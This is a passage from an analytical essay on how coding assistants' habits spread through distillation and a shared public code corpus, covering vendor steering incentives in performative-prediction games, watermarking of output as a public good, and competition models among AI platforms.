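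Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can spread habits directly. A company can do this with its own models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3-0324 on outputs from its reasoning model R1. If a company trains on a competitor's outputs instead, its model can pick up the competitor's habits without any user publishing anything. Jiang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o and 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, but such figures do not show who copied whom. Churilov draws no conclusion about data sharing from the large overlap in invented names, and Patel and colleagues say their method cannot account for distillation.

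A habit can also spread through fine-tuning data that a model wrote. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The OLMo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after the first stage of fine-tuning it did so 14 per cent of the time. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, an imaginary tool for picking random words returned it more often than any other word. The link is only a correlation, but an accidental preference could pass between models this way without going through public repositories.

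In the library example, feedback through the corpus leaves the gap between the assistants unchanged, so whether assistants become more alike is a poor test for that feedback. The convergence that Patel and colleagues found could have arisen without the loop, and the divergence that Qiu and colleagues found does not rule the loop out.

### Following one new habit

The explanations differ most in what they predict after one vendor releases an assistant with a new quirk, such as an unusual name for a temporary variable:

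| Cause | When a rival picks it up | Which rivals | Which habits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human-written data | When its data include the human source, possibly before the release | All that collected the source | Those that people already had |
| Similar tuning | At no fixed time relative to the release | Those with similar methods | Those that the methods favour |
| Distillation | After it trains on the first model's outputs | Those that distil | Any the outputs contain, including unpublished ones |
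| Public corpus | After its data cutoff passes the release | All that scrape the public code | Those that users accept and publish |

Suppose vendor 1 releases an assistant with a quirk in January. Vendor 2 stopped collecting public data in December and releases its next model in June. Vendor 3 collected data until May and releases its next model in August. If the quirk spreads only through the corpus, vendor 3's model should have it and vendor 2's should not. If vendor 2's model has it too, distillation or a common source is more likely.

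Release dates alone cannot show this, because both rivals in the example release their models after the quirk appears. Patel and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues, and Parikh all order models by release date rather than data cutoff, so their trends do not test the prediction. Parikh proposes fine-tuning an open model with and without the model-written examples that contain the favourite word, to see whether the preference disappears when they are removed. This would test the influence of fine-tuning data but not of public repositories.

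A convincing test of whether the shared corpus makes assistants alike would need a quirk that was rare in human writing and in earlier models. It would also need rivals with known training cutoffs before and after the release of the model that introduced the quirk, and counts of the quirk in public code between that release and the cutoffs. Vendors often add newer data during fine-tuning, so researchers would also need the dates of that data or access to the base models. They would have to turn off web search, which lets an assistant copy a habit without having learned it, and record the models' answers early, since vendors withdraw old models.

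Sampling enough answers would be easy if the first vendor were large. With a loop gain of 0.2, the middle estimate for public code, a vendor with half the market that raised a habit by 20 percentage points would raise it by two points in rivals' next models. About 2,200 answers per model would usually be enough to detect a rise from 5 to 7 per cent. For a vendor with 5 per cent of the market, the expected rise would be only 0.2 points, and detecting it would take about 190,000 answers per model. In either case, there would be few independent vendors and cutoffs, so an unrelated change at one company could be mistaken for an effect of the first vendor's change.

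A very strange quirk is easy to trace, but the fine-tuning experiments suggest that models may resist it, so a negative result would not show that ordinary preferences fail to spread. A preference between two equally natural options would be more representative, but rivals might change theirs for other reasons.

A vendor could test whether the loop makes assistants resemble each other by choosing some of its own assistant's preferences at random. It could list 100 pairs of equivalent options, such as two variable names, toss a coin for each pair and train its assistant to favour the winner. If rivals' later models also leaned towards the winners, a common human source could not be the reason, because the coin tosses would be unrelated to any such source.

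Researchers could distinguish the corpus's effect from distillation by using code that users publish for half of the pairs and phrases that the assistant uses only in conversation for the other half. Feedback through public repositories should spread mainly the first kind, whereas distillation from whole conversations should spread both. A rival that distilled only code would still look like one that scraped it, so the researchers would also need to check whether the habits reached every vendor that collects public code and whether they arrived only after each vendor's cutoff.

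## Whether vendors that foresee the loop would behave differently

A vendor that simply retrains takes the corpus as given, although its own assistant wrote part of it. A vendor that accounted for its assistant's effect on the corpus might give the assistant different habits. In the notation of Narang and colleagues, Pᵢ is the slope of vendor i's loss with respect to xᵢ on the present data, and Qᵢ is the additional slope that comes from the data's response to xᵢ. Retraining brings only Pᵢ to zero. At a Nash equilibrium, Pᵢ + Qᵢ must be zero unless xᵢ is at the end of its range, because otherwise the vendor could lower its loss by raising xᵢ slightly if the sum were negative, or lowering it if the sum were positive.

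### The gain from a predictable corpus

In the library example, with its squared loss, a vendor whose training data use library A at frequency μᵢ has an average loss of

½(xᵢ − μᵢ)² + ½μᵢ(1 − μᵢ).

The first part measures how badly the model fits the data. The second measures how unpredictable the data are, and it is largest when A and B are equally common. No model can remove this part, but a vendor can shrink it by moving the corpus away from an even split. When vendor i raises its rate by one point, μᵢ rises by k = a·s·wᵢ points, so

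Pᵢ = xᵢ − μᵢ and Qᵢ = k(½ − xᵢ).

The two terms add up to zero when

xᵢ = μᵢ + (2μᵢ − 1)k / (2(1 − k)).

A vendor that foresees its effect therefore exaggerates the majority in its data. Its rate lies 1/(1 − k) times as far from one half as the frequency it observes. With equal market shares and private data that average 0.8, the assistants' average rates of using A would be:

| Vendors | Assistants write half of the corpus | Assistants write three quarters |
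|---|---|---|
| One | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Two | 0.650 | 0.988 |
| Ten | 0.607 | 0.676 |
| Any number, all ignoring their effect | 0.600 | 0.650 |

In the first column, competition removes most of the steering but not the shared bias, because vendors that ignore their effect still settle ten points above the human rate. Two vendors may not be enough competition in the second column, where assistants write three quarters of the corpus and two foresighted vendors would suggest A almost every time.

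Steering favours the majority library, even if the private data use the minority library more than unaided programmers do. Suppose programmers working unaided used A at a rate of 0.3 and the private data averaged 0.4. Two vendors that only retrained would settle at 0.33, slightly above the human rate. Two vendors that foresaw the loop would settle at 0.25, below it.

The reward for steering is small. A sole vendor that moved from 0.60 to 0.80 would eventually lower its average loss from 0.120 to 0.116, or by 3.3 per cent. Before the corpus responded, however, its loss would rise to 0.140. A vendor with a tenth of the market could lower its loss by only 0.007 per cent if its rivals did not move. The reward shrinks much faster than the market share because a small vendor moves the corpus less and has less reason to move its model.

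Vendors also have motives that the training loss leaves out. If vendor 1 sold a hosting service for library A, it would want rivals' assistants to suggest A too. If it had half the market and raised its own rate of suggesting A by ten points, a rival that simply retrained would end up 2.5 points higher. With a tenth of the market, the same change would raise each rival's rate by about 0.6 points.

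### How competition limits steering

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proves a general version of this result. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's available actions could cause. Steering can lower a firm's loss, compared with ordinary learning from past data, by at most four times the product of this power and the loss's sensitivity to the data. A firm with little performative power therefore gains little by foreseeing the loop.

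They then consider a market in which people divide evenly among firms that all have the same loss. As the number of firms grows, a Nash equilibrium in which all of them use the same model approaches a stable point. If the firms collude, for instance because the same investors own them, their power adds up and they act like a monopoly. Ten colluding vendors in the library example would return to an average rate of 0.80.

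In another of their models, two firms are enough to bring performative power to zero. People change their data to meet a firm's acceptance threshold, and they always go to the firm that offers them the better deal. Competition pushes the threshold down to the lowest level the firms can afford, so neither can demand more. In the library example, two assistant vendors keep some power because their market shares are fixed. Fixed shares seem more realistic for small habits, since few programmers would change assistants over one library.

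### Learning one's own effect

To find a Nash equilibrium, vendors need to know how the data respond to their models. Narang and colleagues give conditions under which the search has a single answer. They call a game strongly monotone if, for some positive number c and every two sets of models x and x′,

(slopes at x − slopes at x′) · (x − x′) ≥ c‖x − x′‖².

Here "slopes" means the list of all players' Pᵢ + Qᵢ. If each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and small steps against the slopes lead to it.

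Their theorem has two main conditions. First, ρ, the measure of feedback strength from the retraining theorem, must be below one half, whereas retraining needs only ρ below 1. Second, the inequality must hold with c = 0 in an artificial game where the models inside the losses stay fixed and the players' choices affect only the data. If both conditions hold, the original game is strongly monotone with c = (1 − 2ρ)α. The library example meets both conditions, with ρ = 0.4, and is strongly monotone with c = 0.2.

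The authors also offer an algorithm for players that do not know their own effect. It assumes that the data are a fixed random part plus a linear response to everyone's models:

zᵢ = ζᵢ + Aᵢxᵢ + A₋ᵢx₋ᵢ.

Each round has three steps:

1. The players collect data under their present models, then add small random changes to the models and collect data again.
2. Each player compares the two samples and updates its estimate of Aᵢ, its own effect on the data.
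3. It uses this estimate to calculate both terms of the slope and adjusts its model.

The expected squared distance from the Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to d/t, where d is the number of parameters and t the number of rounds. In a simpler method, which needs no assumption about the form of the data, each player changes its model at random, observes its loss and adjusts the model accordingly. But cutting the expected squared distance to a tenth then takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10 times as many.

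The faster algorithm would give the wrong answer for the library example. It would estimate k correctly, but it assumes that a vendor can shift the data without making them more predictable. Under that assumption Qᵢ = −k(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is zero whenever the model fits, so the vendors would settle at the ordinary stable point of 0.60. In the example, vendors have a motive to steer only because steering makes the data more predictable, an effect the linear form leaves out. The slower method would detect that effect, but a vendor that releases a few models a year could not run enough rounds. Narang and colleagues also assume that players can see one another's models, but many assistant vendors keep theirs secret.

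Foresight plays a larger role in their experiment with ride prices. They built a simulated market from data on Uber and Lyft trips in Boston, with eleven locations and a nominal fare of about $10. Each company chose how far to depart from that fare, and demand for its rides fell when it raised its price and grew when its rival did. The researchers assumed these responses rather than measuring them, with a 50 per cent price rise cutting demand by 75 per cent.

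The two companies together achieved 89.9 per cent of their best possible joint result, which was mostly revenue, at the Nash equilibrium and 82.9 per cent at the performatively stable equilibrium. Foresight was most valuable to a company whose rival lacked it, because a company that counted all the effects earned more against a rival that ignored them than at the Nash equilibrium. If a company counted its own effect but overlooked its rival's, both companies earned less than at the Nash equilibrium.

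The joint optimum in this comparison is best for the companies, not for passengers. When the companies accounted for all the effects, most locations had higher prices and fewer rides than in a run that left some out. A Nash equilibrium among assistant vendors would likewise serve the vendors' own aims, and users might be worse off than under plain retraining.

### Who pays for marking output

A small market share weakens a vendor's motive to protect the corpus, just as it weakens the motive to steer. A vendor with a tenth of the market bears only about a tenth of the harm that its output does to all vendors' training data. Training loss does not measure this harm, because a corpus full of library A is easy to predict. Suppose instead that each vendor wants its assistant to stay close to the human rate.

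With ten equal vendors, the assistants settle ten points above that rate. If one vendor marks its output so that everyone can remove it, the assistants' share of the remaining corpus falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent and the shared bias falls from 10 to 9.66 points. Its nine rivals each benefit from this 0.34-point reduction as much as it does. If all ten vendors mark their output, the bias falls to 6 points.

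Suppose that marking its output harms a vendor as much as one point of bias, for example because some users dislike it. No vendor would be the only one to mark its output, because it would lose 1 point to gain 0.34. Even if the other nine already marked theirs, the tenth would gain only 0.47. Yet if all ten did so, each would be three points better off, even after subtracting the harm from marking. Marking is therefore a public good, and vendors acting separately would provide too little of it.

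By contrast, a vendor that filters its own training data would keep most of the benefit. If a single vendor could recognise and remove all assistant-written code, its own bias would fall by four points and each rival's by only a quarter of a point, so it would have good reason to pay for the filter. But the filter works best if rivals have marked their output, and a vendor that takes on the burden of marking helps its rivals more than itself. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in general, and adds that users can move to a competitor that does not use watermarks.

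Users face a similar dilemma, which would remain even if vendors cooperated perfectly. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) models people who work in pairs and can do their share themselves, do nothing, or leave it to AI. Using AI can be the best choice for each person even if widespread use degrades later models and leaves everybody worse off. In the model, the outcome depends on how severe the collapse is and how strong the incentive is to do the work without AI.

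*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raised the broader problem, arguing that developers capture much of the profit from public data while others bear the cost of maintaining it.

### What vendors do about it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that a detector with the right key can find. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, examine who has reason to use one. They conclude that a provider has little motive to produce evidence of its role when people generate text with its model and publish it elsewhere. Assistants' output reaches a shared corpus when people publish it this way.

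They expect more interest from companies that buy AI services, including coding tools, because watermarks could show how much their staff use those services. This demand could lead vendors to mark code even without public spirit or a legal duty. But much of that code would presumably stay in private repositories, where marking it does nothing for the shared corpus.

Vendors' practice so far broadly fits this account. Google embeds its SynthID watermark across its commercial AI products and offers a public detector. Meta labels some generated content on its platforms but has no public detector. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) covered images in May and added audio in July. In October the company extended the work to text in the European Union to comply with the AI Act. Text came last and the company gave a legal reason for adding it,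 as one would expect if the private motive were weak. But text is also harder to mark than images, which could also explain why it came last.

Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark generated output in a machine-readable form. A rule that binds every vendor removes the advantage of leaving output unmarked while rivals mark theirs, at least within the European Union. Susser and colleagues note broad exceptions to the labelling duty, for example where a person has reviewed the content. Programmers usually review code before they commit it, so a similar exception for code could exempt much of the relevant text.

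Even a universal watermark would be a poor filter for code. A model can leave a pattern only where it has several acceptable words to choose from, which happens less often in code than in stories. Users' edits weaken the pattern further. Some watermarking methods provably preserve the quality of the text, so users can lose little, but the signal in a single short file may be too weak to detect reliably.

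Even a weak watermark can be used to measure a large collection of text. Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks this way, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. Applied to public repositories, the method could estimate s, the assistant-written share, and each vendor's part of it, even if nobody could tell which files to remove. Susser and colleagues also expect companies to object less to disclosure of such totals than to labels on individual texts.

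Access to detectors limits both uses. OpenAI's public checker covers images, audio and PDFs, but organisations have to apply to check text. OpenAI decides case by case, and those it approves include AI research and academic institutions. Researchers might therefore be able to estimate OpenAI's share of a corpus while rival vendors remained unable to filter out its text. According to *Dream machine* (2026), most companies have not disclosed how far they remove synthetic content from their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much vendors already do to protect themselves.

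A vendor can also protect itself by relying less on the shared corpus. This requires exclusive data, which vendors already use to some extent. Such data can weaken the loop but make the assistants more biased. If all the vendors in the library example cut the corpus weight from 0.8 to 0.6 and replaced it with exclusive data like those they already have, the loop gain would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, but the shared bias would rise from 10 to 17 points because those data lean towards A. Exclusive data would reduce the bias only if they were closer to the human rate.

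*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a content company that decides how much of its data to share with an AI platform, which can then buy more from outside experts. In some cases the company would pay the platform to take its data. Exclusive data may therefore cost less than its scarcity suggests, but the model does not cover several platforms training on one another's output.

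### Whether rivals would choose to differ

Vendors compete for users as well as data, and they can win users by offering what rivals do not. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that each pick one model from a common pool. Each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best, with ties split evenly. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts, weighted by how well its model serves them.

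One of their examples has two platforms, two models and two equally large groups of users:

| | Score with group A | Score with group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.825 |

Model 2 is much better on average, but the platforms choose different models. The platform with model 1 attracts all of group A and earns 0.45. If it switched to model 2, it would share both groups with its rival and earn only 0.4125. In a second example with the same averages, model 2 is better for both groups, and both platforms choose it. Whether rivals choose different models therefore depends on whether a model that is weaker on average serves some large group best.

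A dominant group of users pushes platforms towards the same model. Suppose one model is better than the others for that group by at least ρ (unrelated to the earlier ρ), while scores for everyone else differ by at most Γ. All platforms choosing that model is an equilibrium if the dominant group's share is at least

1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ).

If Γ and ρ are equal, two thirds of the users are enough.

A new model can also make users worse off. When a third model was added to the first example, both platforms switched to it, and users' average score fell from 0.85 to 0.84. In an experiment with five image generators and six groups of simulated users, adding distinct models made the market more diverse, while adding a strong model similar to the existing leader made it less diverse. Adding platforms increased both diversity and users' average score, although the theory allows the opposite. Some versions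 of the game have no equilibrium in which every platform sticks to one model, so platforms can keep switching forever, and users' experience would then oscillate even if no model ever retrained.

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) describes a different way for better models to harm users. In the simplest case, m vendors predict which of two answers a user wants, and each user picks a vendor that gets it right. Let α be the share of users who want the less common answer. If every vendor offers the more common answer, each gets 1/m of the market. A vendor that switches to the less common answer gets all the users who want it, a share of α, so it gains from switching only if α is above 1/m.

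With three vendors and α = 0.40, at least one vendor offers each answer, and every user finds what they want. Suppose better models can use more of the context, so that the less common answer is right for only 30 per cent of users in a given situation. That is below one third, so all three vendors now offer the common answer and 30 per cent of users get the wrong one. Each vendor has become more accurate, but users as a whole are worse off. Simulations of image classification showed the same pattern, with better image features sometimes leading to more errors for users. The result depends on users being able to find the vendor that suits each request, an assumption that is less realistic for programmers who rely on a single assistant.

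Neither model includes retraining on a shared corpus. The platforms in the first choose from models that do not learn from one another's output, and the vendors in the second face a fixed data distribution. The theory of Vu and colleagues includes shared data but not users who choose between vendors.

A small calculation suggests how the two could interact. Suppose 30 per cent of programmers want library B, and three vendors all offer only A. If the programmers who want B accept A anyway and publish the result, B will make up only 15 per cent of a corpus half written by assistants. At the true level of demand, offering B would be worthwhile for a fourth vendor, since 0.30 is above one quarter. If vendors judged demand by the corpus, it would take seven vendors. The corpus would reflect the true demand if the programmers replaced A with B before publishing, and vendors could also find that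 demand in their own records of rejected suggestions.
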